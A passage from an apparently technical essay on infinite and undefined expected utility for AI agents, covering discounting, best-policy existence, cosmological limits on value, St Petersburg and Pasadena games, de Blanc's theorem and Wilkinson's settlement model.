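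A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 meets this condition, because two histories with the same first n steps can differ in value by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as n grows. The undiscounted one-off reward violates the condition only at the history in which the agent waits forever. That history has a utility of 0, but after any finite number of its steps, the agent could still get almost 1 by collecting later.

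If there are finitely many actions and percepts at each step, continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for weighted sums, and Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument for general utilities. The argument starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible value.

1. There are only finitely many first actions, so infinitely many policies in the series must share one. Keep those and drop the rest.
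2. Among the policies that remain, infinitely many also agree on what to do at step 2 after each possible first percept. Keep those, and continue in the same way for every later step.
3. The shared choices define a new policy. For any number of steps, it agrees over that time with policies in the series that are as close to the best as one likes.
4. By continuity, whatever happens after enough steps hardly affects the value. The new policy must therefore reach the highest possible value.

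For the one-off reward, the first three steps turn the sequence "collect at step 10", "collect at step 100", "collect at step 1,000", … into "never collect". The fourth step fails because utility isn't continuous at "never collect". The argument also requires a finite number of actions. An agent that can name any whole number n and immediately receive 1 − 1/n has no best choice under any discount factor.

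A best policy can exist even when utility isn't continuous. Only a sudden drop in utility in the limit can rule one out; a sudden rise does no harm. Suppose utility is 1 if a reactor never melts down and 0 if it ever does. This utility isn't continuous, since a meltdown can follow any number of safe steps, but some policy still gives the best chance of avoiding a meltdown forever. There may be no best policy when the goal is for something to happen eventually, with no deadline. If an agent has one chance to launch a probe, and a launch at step t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t, the agent can always do better by postponing the launch, as with the one-off reward.

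A goal with no deadline can also leave an agent without guidance even when a best policy exists. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and who wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" is a best policy. But no single answer affects whether he wins, so if he considers his answers one at a time, he never has a reason to say "1".

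Even when a best policy exists, there may be no algorithm that can find it. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that, under the standard definition of value, no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's actions. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a program may never be able to confirm the tie. They avoid this difficulty by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and, with a modified definition of value, obtain a version of AIXI that a program can approximate in this way, even over an infinite future.

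### Why continuous utility is bounded

A continuous utility function also has to be bounded if there are finitely many actions and percepts. Suppose it weren't. With 2 actions and 3 percepts, for example, histories fall into 6 groups according to what happens at step 1. If utility had a ceiling in each group, the highest ceiling would hold for all histories, so utility has no ceiling in at least one group. If we divide that group into 6 according to what happens at step 2, at least one of the smaller groups has no ceiling, and we can repeat this forever.

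These choices define a single endless history. For any number of its first steps, some histories that share those steps have arbitrarily high utilities. But this history has a particular utility, say 50, so by continuity all histories that share enough of its first steps must have utilities between 49 and 51, which is a contradiction. The same argument applied to very low utilities shows that utility is also bounded below.

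If a machine's utility is the number of steps it runs before breaking down, its utility function is unbounded and cannot be continuous at the history in which it never breaks down. Other histories that share the first n steps of this endless history have utilities of at least n, so their utilities grow without limit as n increases, and no number assigned to the endless history can be that limit. This is true even if the machine is certain to break down at some point.

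This result depends on the number of possible percepts being finite. If an agent could observe any whole number at the first step and receive that much utility, its utility would be continuous but unbounded. The assumption is reasonable for a machine, because real sensors can register only finitely many different inputs in one step. But it means that anyone who wants unbounded utility has to give up continuity, and with it the guarantee of a best policy.

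A similar argument shows that if utility is continuous, then for any margin, however small, there is a fixed number of steps after which nothing that happens can change utility by more than that margin, whatever the history so far. For a discounted sum, that number is the effective horizon in Leike's sense. For other continuous utilities it can be far larger, but it is always finite. A continuous utility therefore can't give the state of the world the same importance at every date, however distant.

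### Why learning algorithms rely on γ below 1

The standard learning algorithms, which repeatedly improve a guess at the value of each situation, rest on an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It relates the value of each situation s to the values of the situations that may follow:

V(s) = the maximum over actions of [immediate reward + γ · expected value of V at the next situation].

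Each round, called a Bellman update, puts the current guess for V into the right-hand side to get the next guess. To see why this shrinks the error, suppose the current guess is wrong by at most d in any situation.

1. The expected value at the next situation is an average of guesses that are each wrong by at most d, so it is also wrong by at most d.
2. Multiplying by γ reduces this error to at most γd. The immediate reward adds no error if the algorithm knows it.
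3. If the figure for each action is wrong by at most γd, the maximum of these figures is wrong by at most γd too.

After n updates the error is at most γⁿd, which shrinks to zero if γ is below 1. The equation also has at most one bounded solution, because an update would have to bring two different ones closer together while leaving both unchanged. An algorithm that learns from experience replaces the exact averages with noisy samples, but standard convergence proofs for it still rely on this shrinking.

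At γ = 1 the argument shows only that the error doesn't grow. If an agent stays in one situation and receives a reward of 1 at every step, the guesses at γ = 0.99 are 0, 1, 1.99, 2.97 and so on, approaching 100. At γ = 1 they are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, growing without limit, and the equation V = 1 + V has no solution. If the reward is 0 at every step, the equation becomes V = V, which every number solves, so a wrong first guess never improves. Some undiscounted problems cause no trouble. For example, if a problem ends after a fixed number of steps, each update makes the values exact one step further back from the end.

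Convergence therefore slows as γ approaches 1. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting size can take about 4,600 updates at γ = 0.999, ten times as many as at γ = 0.99.

Without discounting, an agent can choose badly even when it knows the correct value of every action. In the case of the one-off reward, an agent that hasn't yet collected can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough, so the correct value of waiting is 1 at every step. Collecting at step t gives 1 − 1/t. An agent that always takes the action with the higher value will therefore wait forever and receive nothing.

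## Whether a physically finite universe settles the matter

All these failures require an infinite total value or infinite time. If neither is physically possible, the failures may never affect an actual agent.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that models of agents should use only finite sets because the universe can hold only a finite amount of information. He relies on the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits. This limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so a limit of 10^124 bits will hold for the next trillion years. Hibbard's agents therefore have finitely many possible actions and observations, and they model the world with programs that have a fixed amount of memory.

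The benefits are mainly logical. AIXI is uncomputable because it considers all programs, but Hibbard proves that an agent can find the most probable fixed-memory model of its history in finite time. In a theory about finitely many objects, one can also settle any statement in principle by checking every case. Hibbard concludes that such agents avoid the difficulties Gödel's incompleteness theorems create for agents that try to prove things about their successors.

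Finite memory doesn't make the total value finite, though. A program with one bit of memory can model a lamp that stays on forever, and if each time step with the lamp on is worth 1, the undiscounted total is infinite. Hibbard's agents avoid an infinite total only because they discount future value. For an undiscounted total to be finite, physics has to limit how much can ever happen, as well as how much the world can hold at once.

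### How much matter is within reach

In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy has a constant density and makes the expansion of space accelerate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what this means for a civilisation that spreads through space. Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years, so a signal will cover a smaller share of the distance between them in each such period. If the expansion had already reached that rate, a light signal sent today would reach galaxies now 8.7 billion light years away in its first 12 billion years. It would cover another 4.3 billion light years of today's distances in the next 12 billion years, then 2.2 billion, and so on. These distances shrink like the terms of a discounted sum and add up to about 17.3 billion light years.

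Ord calculates that the actual expansion of the universe limits our reach to 16.5 billion light-years. The sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. Its edge is called the event horizon, and according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), a universe has one only if its expansion accelerates. About three galaxies move out of reach every year. In roughly 150 billion years, nothing sent from our Local Group of 55 galaxies will be able to reach any other group.

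### What the energy can buy

A finite stock of matter could still support endless activity if each step used less and less energy. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, argue that accelerating expansion prevents this. They imagine machines that spread out at almost the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it home. Beams sent from more than halfway to the horizon never arrive, so energy can be collected from only an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the returning light, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. The home base can therefore collect at most 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

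The horizon also gives off faint radiation that keeps space at about 3 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. A computer can't stay colder than its surroundings without using energy, and its temperature sets the minimum energy needed to process a bit. Here that minimum is about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole future of any civilisation that does its computing in one place. Krauss and Starkman find that computing where the energy is found and sending back only the results would yield about a sixth as much.

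The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity could reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars, enough to support about 10^35 biological human lives or 10^58 digital minds.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, use physical limits to argue that our decisions can only affect a finite amount of value. They also show that economic growth can't continue at a fixed percentage forever, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years, when a civilisation limited by the speed of light would barely have crossed the Milky Way.

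This matters for discounted models, whose totals are infinite if growth outpaces the discount factor. Any constant discount factor γ below 1 eventually outweighs cubic growth, so on this argument every total discounted this way is finite. A finite total may still be far too large to be useful. If 2% growth lasted for 100,000 yearly steps and then stopped, the total at γ = 0.99 would have more than 400 digits, and nearly all of it would come from the years around the end of growth.

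### If dark energy fades

The horizon and its associated minimum temperature depend on dark energy continuing to drive the expansion. Measurements released in 2024 and 2025 by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey in Arizona that maps millions of galaxies, cast some doubt on this. Combined with other data, they favour dark energy that has weakened over the last few billion years. The 2025 results favour this by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova data used, while physicists usually require five for a discovery. Even if the weakening were confirmed, the far future would remain uncertain, because dark energy could level off or fade away. Ord warns that his limits may not hold if the expansion stops accelerating.

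Total recoverable energy might be finite even in a universe that expands forever without a constant dark energy. Krauss and Starkman consider this case in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. An infinite amount of energy may eventually come within range, but matter thins out as space expands, and a machine can collect it only from a limited region. They calculate that the collection rate eventually falls faster than 1/t, so the total is finite for the same reason that the power weights 1/k^1.5 have a finite sum.

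*Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* summarises the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal for living forever on a finite supply of energy. A civilisation would keep slowing down and cooling, so that each thought took longer and used less energy than the one before. If the nth thought used 1/n² joules, for example, infinitely many thoughts would use only about 1.64 joules in total. The scheme fails if there is a minimum energy per thought, and the horizon's temperature sets such a minimum.

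Without a permanent horizon, the case against Dyson has to rest on engineering. Krauss and Starkman argue that living things have to get rid of waste heat, which may set a separate minimum temperature. Hibernating for ever longer periods would save energy, but it requires an alarm clock that never fails. Computing with almost no energy loss doesn't solve the problem, because a finite memory has to erase old contents to make room for new ones, and erasure uses energy. These are good reasons for doubt, but they are less secure than a limit set by the temperature of space. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the universe's far future, lists a later attempt to show that hibernation could work in some models beyond the simplest accelerating one.

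### Endless worlds and random brains

Even if our civilisation has a finite future, the universe as a whole may not. Many cosmologists think that space expanded extremely fast just after the Big Bang, a process called inflation. In many versions of the theory, inflation never stops everywhere and keeps producing new regions like ours. According to *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009), most popular models of inflation predict an infinite set of these "bubbles". We could never reach the others, even by travelling at the speed of light forever, because the space in between grows too quickly.

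A civilisation might be able to influence later regions. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* considers whether a doomed civilisation could send messages to a new inflating region, whose inhabitants could then send messages onwards. According to the *Resource Letter*, the obstacles are formidable, but the resulting branching tree could still contain infinitely many civilised regions. If messages can be passed on this way, a single action today could have infinitely many effects.

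Constant dark energy creates a different problem. It limits the energy that anyone can collect, but it also keeps space very slightly warm forever. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that at least some versions of the standard cosmology imply a universe that lasts forever in a state where random fluctuations can produce life. Given endless time, even complete human brains would form by chance again and again. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains.

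Sandberg and Manheim reply that we can't influence Boltzmann brains, so the brains are irrelevant to our decisions. They allow one exception, an action that could destroy space-time and so prevent the brains from forming. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, also accepts that we can affect only a finite amount of good or bad, but he sees this as a problem because, if the world already contains infinite value, adding a finite amount leaves the total unchanged.

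Both are right, but about different agents. An agent that adds up only its own rewards can ignore what happens in places it can't reach, while an agent whose utility is the total welfare of the universe can do so only if it compares actions by the differences they make, as Tarsney and Wilkinson recommend.

### A small credence is enough

The argument so far assumes that the physics is known, but an agent that maximises expected value also has to consider the chance that the physics is wrong. Suppose the agent assigns a 99.9% chance to everything ending after a million steps and a 0.1% chance to an endless future, with a reward of 1 per step in both cases. The finite future adds 999,000 to the expected total, but the endless future makes that total infinite. The same would be true if the chance of an endless future were one in a trillion.

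Sandberg and Manheim accept that the chance of physics allowing infinities is very small but not zero. They expect future discoveries to tighten the known limits, as relativity did when it ruled out motions that Newton's mechanics had allowed. This is a reason for a low credence, but any credence above zero leaves the matter unsettled. In *the upper limit of value*, a discussion of their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter puts the chance that we misunderstand the physics and infinities are possible above 0.1%, which is too high to dismiss.

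Sandberg and Manheim hold that a probability is meaningless for decisions if it is so small that no evidence the universe could contain would convince an agent that the event had happened. This rule excludes infinitesimal probabilities, but it doesn't exclude the chance that current cosmology is wrong, which is far larger and which ordinary evidence can raise or lower.

The agent's designers could set the probability of an endless future to exactly zero, but then no observation could ever raise it. The standard models of ideal agents don't do this. AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment, including one that gives a reward of 1 forever. An agent that averaged over all of Hibbard's fixed-memory programs would also give some weight to an environment like that. Without discounting, both agents' expected total reward would be infinite, even if the universe were finite. The expected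 total depends on which futures the agent considers possible, and physics can't settle that.

### Adding up rewards to a fixed date

A finite universe suggests replacing the discount factor with a fixed lifetime, so that every step counts equally up to a final step T. Tětek and colleagues propose studying this case because results that don't depend on discounting would have stronger implications for the long term. Hibbard mentions an existing design with a fixed lifetime, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own program only after proving that the new one will collect more expected reward up to a final time.

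If there are finitely many actions and percepts, the agent can find its best policy in T rounds by working backwards. At step T it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. At step T − 1 it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value at step T, and so on back to the present.

The agent also accepts long projects. If it has at least 256 steps left, it will give up an income of 0.1 per step for the 230-step project that an agent with γ = 0.99 always refuses. More generally, it accepts any project that takes less than 90% of its remaining time.

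The faults of a finite horizon appear near its end. Suppose an agent manages a forest. At each step it can harvest a little timber, worth 1, or cut down all the trees, which is worth 5 but leaves nothing for later. With one step left, it should cut everything down. With two steps left, it should harvest once and then cut everything down, for a total of 6. With 100 steps left, it should harvest 99 times and then cut everything down, for a total of 104. It gives no weight to what happens at step 101. By contrast, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 never cuts the forest down, because harvesting forever is worth 100 to it.

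An agent that plans for the wrong end date can lose much of the reward available to it. If it expects to stop at step 100 but runs until step 1,000, it collects 104 and then spends 900 steps with no forest, when it could have collected 1,004. Choosing a late date works well here, since an agent that plans for 1,000 steps and stops after 100 loses only 4. But a late date is dangerous with the one-off reward of 1 − 1/t, because an agent that plans for 1,000 steps waits until the last one to collect. If someone switches it off at step 100, it gets nothing instead of 0.99.

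A physically finite universe doesn't give the agent a useful date for collecting the one-off reward either. If T is a trillion years away and each step lasts a year, the agent waits a trillion years to collect, and gains less than 0.01 compared with collecting in year 100.

Instead of a fixed end date, an agent can use a moving window, always counting the next m steps equally. Hibbard describes an agent of this kind from work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. But its weights aren't time consistent, and it would put off the one-off reward forever, like Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a window of two steps. In the forest example, the agent always plans to cut down the trees at the end of its window, so the forest survives only because the window keeps moving.

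An agent can instead assign a probability to each possible end date and weight each step by the chance that it will still be running at that step. Uncertainty about the end date then acts as a form of discounting.

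## Infinite expectations from finite outcomes

An agent can be certain to stop eventually and still have an infinite expected total. Suppose it earns 1 per step, with a 1/2 chance of running for 2 steps, a 1/4 chance of 4 steps, a 1/8 chance of 8 steps and so on. Every possible lifetime is finite, but each adds exactly 1 to the expected total. Weighting each step by the chance that the agent will still be running doesn't make the total finite. That chance is at least 1/k at step k, so these weights, like the harmonic ones, have no finite sum.

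### The St Petersburg game

This is the St Petersburg game, in which a run of n coin tosses pays 2ⁿ, but the prize is steps of life instead of money. Nearly all the value lies in prizes that almost nobody wins. If the bank caps the prize at 2²⁰ dollars, a little over $1 million, a ticket is worth $21 on average. If the cap is 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the ticket is worth $41. The player has only a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the first cap, but without a cap those rare prizes make the expected value infinite.

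Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, observe that few people would pay more than $20 to play the St. Petersburg game. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by arguing that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of money, the game has an expected utility of 2 ln 2, the same as a sure $4 (for a player with no other wealth). But *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Karl Menger with showing in 1934 that prizes can grow fast enough to offset the falling value of each extra dollar. If the prize is e^(2ⁿ) dollars, its logarithm is 2ⁿ, and the expected utility is infinite again. Chen and Wang add that the player should then prefer even a tiny fraction of the ticket to any fixed sum. A smaller share only subtracts a constant from the logarithm, so the expected utility stays infinite.

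Discounting has the same weakness. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, points out that an agent with a discount factor will still give up any amount for a ticket if the expected prizes grow fast enough. Suppose each toss takes one step and γ = 0.99. The ordinary game is then worth 99. If the prize multiplies by 2.02 per toss instead of 2, the game is worth 9,999, and at 2.03 it is worth an infinite amount. Casper also describes a trap for an agent that values a ticket at infinity. Whatever it wins is finite, so it will always hand back its winnings and pay a fee to play again.

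### The Pasadena game

In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, some of the prizes are losses. If the coin takes n tosses, the player gains 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplied by their probabilities, the prizes contribute

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the running sum approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. But the gains and the losses each add up to infinity, so a different order can give a different total.

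| Order of the terms | Sum |
|---|---|
| One gain, then one loss | 0.69 |
| One gain, then two losses | 0.35 |
| One gain, then four losses | 0 |
| Two gains, then one loss | 1.04 |

One can reach any total this way. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect what the player may win, so there is no reason to treat one of these totals, rather than another, as the expected value. Every prize in the Altadena game is 1 higher than in the Pasadena game, so the player does better however the coin lands. Yet expected utility theory can't rank the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, as Wilkinson (2024) notes in *Flummoxing expectations*.

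Kenny Easwaran has proposed valuing a game by its "weak expectation", the number that the average payoff of many independent plays is very likely to be close to. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation, but Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified version of the game to argue that this number may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. That is a serious problem for an agent deciding about the whole future, which will happen only once.

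### Mixtures with other gambles

A one-in-a-billion chance of a St Petersburg ticket still has an infinite expected value, just as a tiny chance of an endless future does. Any gamble that includes the Pasadena game, with any probability above zero, has no expected value. The game's gains contribute an infinite amount to the expectation, and so do its losses, and both amounts are still infinite if the chance of playing is one in a billion. The gamble's other outcomes can add to the gains or the losses but can't reduce either.

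### De Blanc's theorem

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves, under three assumptions, that designers cannot keep such games out of the beliefs of an agent like AIXI if its utility is unbounded.

- The agent gives every computable environment some probability above zero, and a program can calculate a lower limit for each one. For example, one can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give program i a weight of at least 2^(−i).
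- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility has no ceiling, and a program can confirm this by finding finite strings of percepts that guarantee more than any given amount.

An agent whose utility is the number of steps a machine runs before breaking down meets the last two conditions. Once it has seen the machine break after a million steps, its utility is a million.

1. For any number m, a program can find a string of percepts that guarantees a utility above m. It checks all possible strings in parallel, so that a check that never finishes can't hold up the rest.
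2. Take any program that prints a number m and stops. One can turn it into an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far, runs the program to get m, and then supplies the string for m, whatever the agent does. This conversion is mechanical, so a program can work out the number of the new environment in the list.
3. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. If it weren't, there would be a constant c such that f(n) + c is greater than B(n) for every n. But one can write a program that finds its own number m in the list and prints f(m) + c. B(m) is then at least f(m) + c, which is a contradiction.
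4. Let q(n) be a number so large that every environment built from the first n programs has a probability of at least 1/q(n). A program can compute such a q, because it can compute the lower limits on the probabilities. So B(n) is greater than q(n) for infinitely many n.
5. For each such n, consider the environment built from the program that prints B(n). Its utility is at least B(n) and its probability is at least 1/q(n), so it adds at least 1 to the expected utility.

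A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot converge. Expected utility is therefore infinite or undefined, and it is undefined if utility is also unbounded below in the same way.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Weights have to shrink at a rate that a program can calculate, but the largest numbers that short programs can print grow faster than any such rate. A program only slightly longer than the one that prints 10^100 can print a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, so the gain in utility far outweighs the small loss of probability.

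The environments in the proof ignore the agent's actions, so the result holds for every policy. Experience doesn't change this, because these environments reproduce all past percepts with certainty. By Bayes' rule, new evidence therefore never makes them less probable than they were at the start.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives a shorter version of the theorem, in which the agent asks its environment a single question and receives a whole number that determines its utility. The expected values of a computable utility function converge only if the function is bounded. A fixed lifetime therefore doesn't guarantee convergence when a single step can be worth any amount.

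### What each way out costs

One of the four ways De Blanc gives to escape the result is to let utility depend on the world instead of on perceptions. De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends on perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since it is like assuming that people care about seeing their families and not about the families themselves. Without this assumption the theorem no longer applies, but expected utility still isn't guaranteed to be finite. Short programs can describe worlds with enormous populations, so much the same argument may work for an agent that values happy people.

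Utility could also be uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it. De Blanc's example is an agent whose utility is the length of the shortest program that produces its percepts. This utility is unbounded, but the i-th program in the list can produce only sequences with a description of roughly log₂ i bits. If that program has a weight of about 2^(−i), the sum is finite. However, it's hard to see why anyone would want an agent with this goal.

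A third option is to consider fewer environments, but the agent can then never learn that it is in one of those excluded. Even without exclusions, the choice of prior can make an agent misbehave drastically. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes, for example, a prior that includes every computable environment but makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary computable policy for as long as its expected rewards don't fall too close to zero.

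The set of environments must also be restricted enough to keep the expected running time finite. Suppose an agent considers only programs with limited memory, and gives a weight of 1/2^m to an m-bit counter that keeps a machine running for 2^m steps. Each value of m adds 1 to the expected running time, so the total is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game.

De Blanc suggests that the simplest way to avoid the problem is to bound the utility function. Wyeth and Hutter in effect do this, because their continuous utility functions are bounded when there are finitely many actions and percepts.

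### Settlements that multiply and die out

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that a fairly ordinary picture of the far future raises the same problem as De Blanc's contrived environments, so the problem may matter outside the theory of ideal agents. Wilkinson assumes that a life counts equally whenever it takes place, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it, and that the best option has the highest expected value. Wilkinson sets aside infinitely valuable outcomes.

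Wilkinson first considers the possibility that someone will one day play a Pasadena game with moral value as the prize. That possibility alone would make the expected value of every option undefined, but Wilkinson doesn't find the argument conclusive. We may know that nobody will play the game, and someone who gives every outcome some probability need not also give some to every probability distribution over outcomes.

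The main argument uses a model of what happens after some distant date, when present evidence supports no specific predictions. By then, life might exist in many isolated settlements, perhaps because the expansion of space has carried them out of one another's reach. In any period, each settlement may die out or found a new one, independently of the others, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. Every year of every settlement has the same value, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the size of the total depends on the number of settlement-years.

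Suppose the two rates are equal, with time measured in average settlement lifetimes. If there is one settlement at the start, the chance that any exist at time t is 1/(1 + t), and if any do, there are 1 + t of them on average. At time 99, for example, there is a 1% chance that any settlements exist, and an average of 100 if they do. The expected number is therefore always exactly 1, so its total over endless time is infinite, even though the settlements are certain to die out eventually.

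The 2022 working paper *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives the distribution of the total. If settlements die out at rate μ and found new ones at rate λ, the probability density of a total of x settlement-years is

p(x) = √(μ/λ) · I₁(2x√(μλ)) / (x · e^(x(μ+λ)))

where I₁ is a standard function (a modified Bessel function) that is close to e^z/√(2πz) when z is large. At μ = λ = 1 the exponentials cancel, which leaves

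p(x) ≈ 1/(2√π · x^1.5)

The density falls as x^(−3/2). The chance of a total above x is the area under this curve beyond x, which is about 1/√(πx). Making x 100 times larger therefore makes the chance only 10 times smaller.

| Total x, in settlement lifetimes | Chance of a larger total | Contribution of totals up to x to the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8% | about 17 |
| 100,000 | 0.18% | about 178 |
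| 10 million | 0.018% | about 1,784 |

The last column grows tenfold with each row, without limit. If life were certain to be good, the expected value would be infinite. With an even chance that it is bad, the expected value is undefined, because it combines infinite gains with infinite losses. Wilkinson calls a simplified version of this distribution the Aquila game. Anyone who gives the model any nonzero probability has an overall distribution that includes this one.

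### Objections to the model

Wilkinson accepts that the number of settlements may have a limit but argues that we don't know this, so the model keeps some probability of growth without limit. The model also doesn't require anything to last forever, since the Aquila game gives no probability to an infinite total.

The universe's accelerating expansion would isolate settlements, but it also limits our reach to about 20 billion galaxies, by Ord's figures. With finitely many places to settle, the power law would eventually stop holding. Wilkinson mentions the creation of new "baby universes" as another possible source of isolated settlements, but that is far more speculative. The argument therefore depends on a small credence that the limits are wrong or that someone can get around them.

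A single disaster might also strike every settlement at once, perhaps through some exotic physical process. The chance of total extinction would then stop falling as settlements multiplied. Wilkinson answers that such processes may be physically impossible. If the agent assigns any probability to their being impossible, its overall gamble still includes a chance of the Aquila game.

Finally, the expected value is still undefined if good futures are more likely than bad ones. The two are surely not equally likely. Wilkinson accepts this, and thinks future people are more likely to aim to make their descendants happy than miserable. Shifting the odds to 90% and 10%, which gives a "Skewed Aquila game", only multiplies two infinite amounts by different numbers.

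Another difficulty is that the power law holds only if settlements found new ones at exactly the rate they die out. If they found new ones 1% less often than they die out, the average total is just 100 lifetimes. If they do so 1% more often, there is about a 1% chance that they never die out, in which case the total is infinite. Wilkinson meant to exclude outcomes of this kind.

If the rates are uncertain, however, the expected total can be infinite without an exact balance. The average total is 1 divided by the gap between the rates (again with μ = 1). If the death rate is higher and the gap is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the expected total is infinite even though settlements are certain to die out, because the reciprocal of such a number has an infinite mean. Chen and Wang use the same calculation as an example of how easily infinite averages arise.

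### Extending expected value theory

If every option has an undefined expected value, the theory can't even say that two identical options are equally good. Wilkinson tests possible replacements on five choices:

- two breakfast cereals that leave the prospects for the future the same;
- saving a life now or doing nothing;
- making good futures more likely relative to bad ones;
- making it more likely that humanity survives;
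- options that combine several of these effects.

One remedy is to be sensitive to risk, so that extra value counts for less in very good futures and extra loss counts for less in very bad ones. The 2022 paper shows that taking the fourth root of the total, keeping its sign, gives the Aquila game an expected utility of 0. A square root isn't quite enough. The fourth root handles all five choices, but it could fail for a distribution with heavier tails. Wilkinson also objects that an attitude to risk shouldn't depend on which gambles the world happens to offer, and that there are strong independent arguments for risk neutrality in ethics.

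To keep risk neutrality, one could compare options by the differences between them. Mark Colyvan's Relative Expectation Theory pairs the worst outcomes of one option with the worst of the other, the median with the median and so on, and takes the average difference. Saving a life then beats doing nothing, because every pair differs by the value of that life. But if one option is certain extinction, with a value of 0, the difference is the Aquila game, and the comparison fails. Weak expectations also fail, because the average of many plays does not converge to any number. The average of 100 plays is about 100 times as spread out as a single play.

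Wilkinson's own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, leaves out a small share ε of the probability at each end of the distribution, takes the expected value of what remains, and finds the limit as ε shrinks to zero. The two tails of the Aquila game cancel for every ε, so its value is 0. A stronger version does the same with Colyvan's paired differences and can rank the options in all five choices.

One drawback of the theory is that it violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Cutting both ends at the same speed may also seem arbitrary, since cutting one end faster could give a different answer. Wilkinson replies that only equal cuts always value a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. This is a reasonable defence if one already accepts that symmetric gambles should be valued that way, but the original idea of expected value doesn't require it.

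Suppose the chance that settled life is good rises from 50% to 51%. In the settlement model, this change is worth about 6.4 settlement lifetimes if one leaves out a thousandth of the probability at each end, about 6,400 if one leaves out a millionth, and about 6.4 million if one leaves out a billionth. The value grows without limit as less probability is left out, so the change outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. The same holds for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction if the future is more likely to be good than bad.

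According to Wilkinson, rival extensions by Easwaran and Christopher Meacham have the same consequence, and any faithful extension of expected value theory probably will too. So the theory can again guide choices, but its guidance depends entirely on the extreme tails, where the evidence is weakest. Wilkinson also allows that more complicated models of the future might produce distributions that even this theory can't evaluate.

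### Agents with learned world models

An agent that learns its world model from data doesn't meet de Blanc's first assumption, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to it. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters and works with numbers of limited size, so it can't represent every computable environment.

However, its values may then depend on an arbitrary cutoff. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the largest power of 2 is 2^127. A program that adds up the expected value of the St Petersburg game in this format and ignores larger prizes values a ticket at 127. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same program values the same ticket at 1,023.

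Most language models name a finite price for the game, but their prices are inconsistent. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. With some randomness in the answers, 26 models named a finite sum, and the median was $10. When the researchers capped the game at 20 tosses, 26 models bid its expected value of $21. The capped game never pays more than the full one and sometimes pays less, yet the figures imply that at least a dozen models offered about twice as much or more for it. Most of the models gave only a number, without reasoning first, so they might do better if they could reason before answering.

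Models fitted to real data can also have infinite expectations. If the chance of a loss above x falls like 1/x^α, the average loss is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and for cyber losses, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. In the settlement model, α is 0.5. Chen and Wang accept that real losses are finite because the total amount of money is finite, but they find that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and warn that capping them by hand can mislead. A finite record has a finite average, so observations alone can't rule out an infinite mean. An agent that learned such a distribution and extrapolated it would expect an infinite loss without considering all computable worlds.

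An agent that can invent new hypotheses may lose the protection of a fixed, finite list. If it writes programs, treats each as a possible description of the world and gives shorter ones more weight, its beliefs move closer to those assumed in de Blanc's theorem the longer it works. It never finishes summing over all possible programs, so its estimate of expected utility is always finite. But if utility is unbounded, one new program can outweigh all the earlier ones, and the agent's choice may then depend on when it stops thinking.

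## Bounded utility and gambles with extinction

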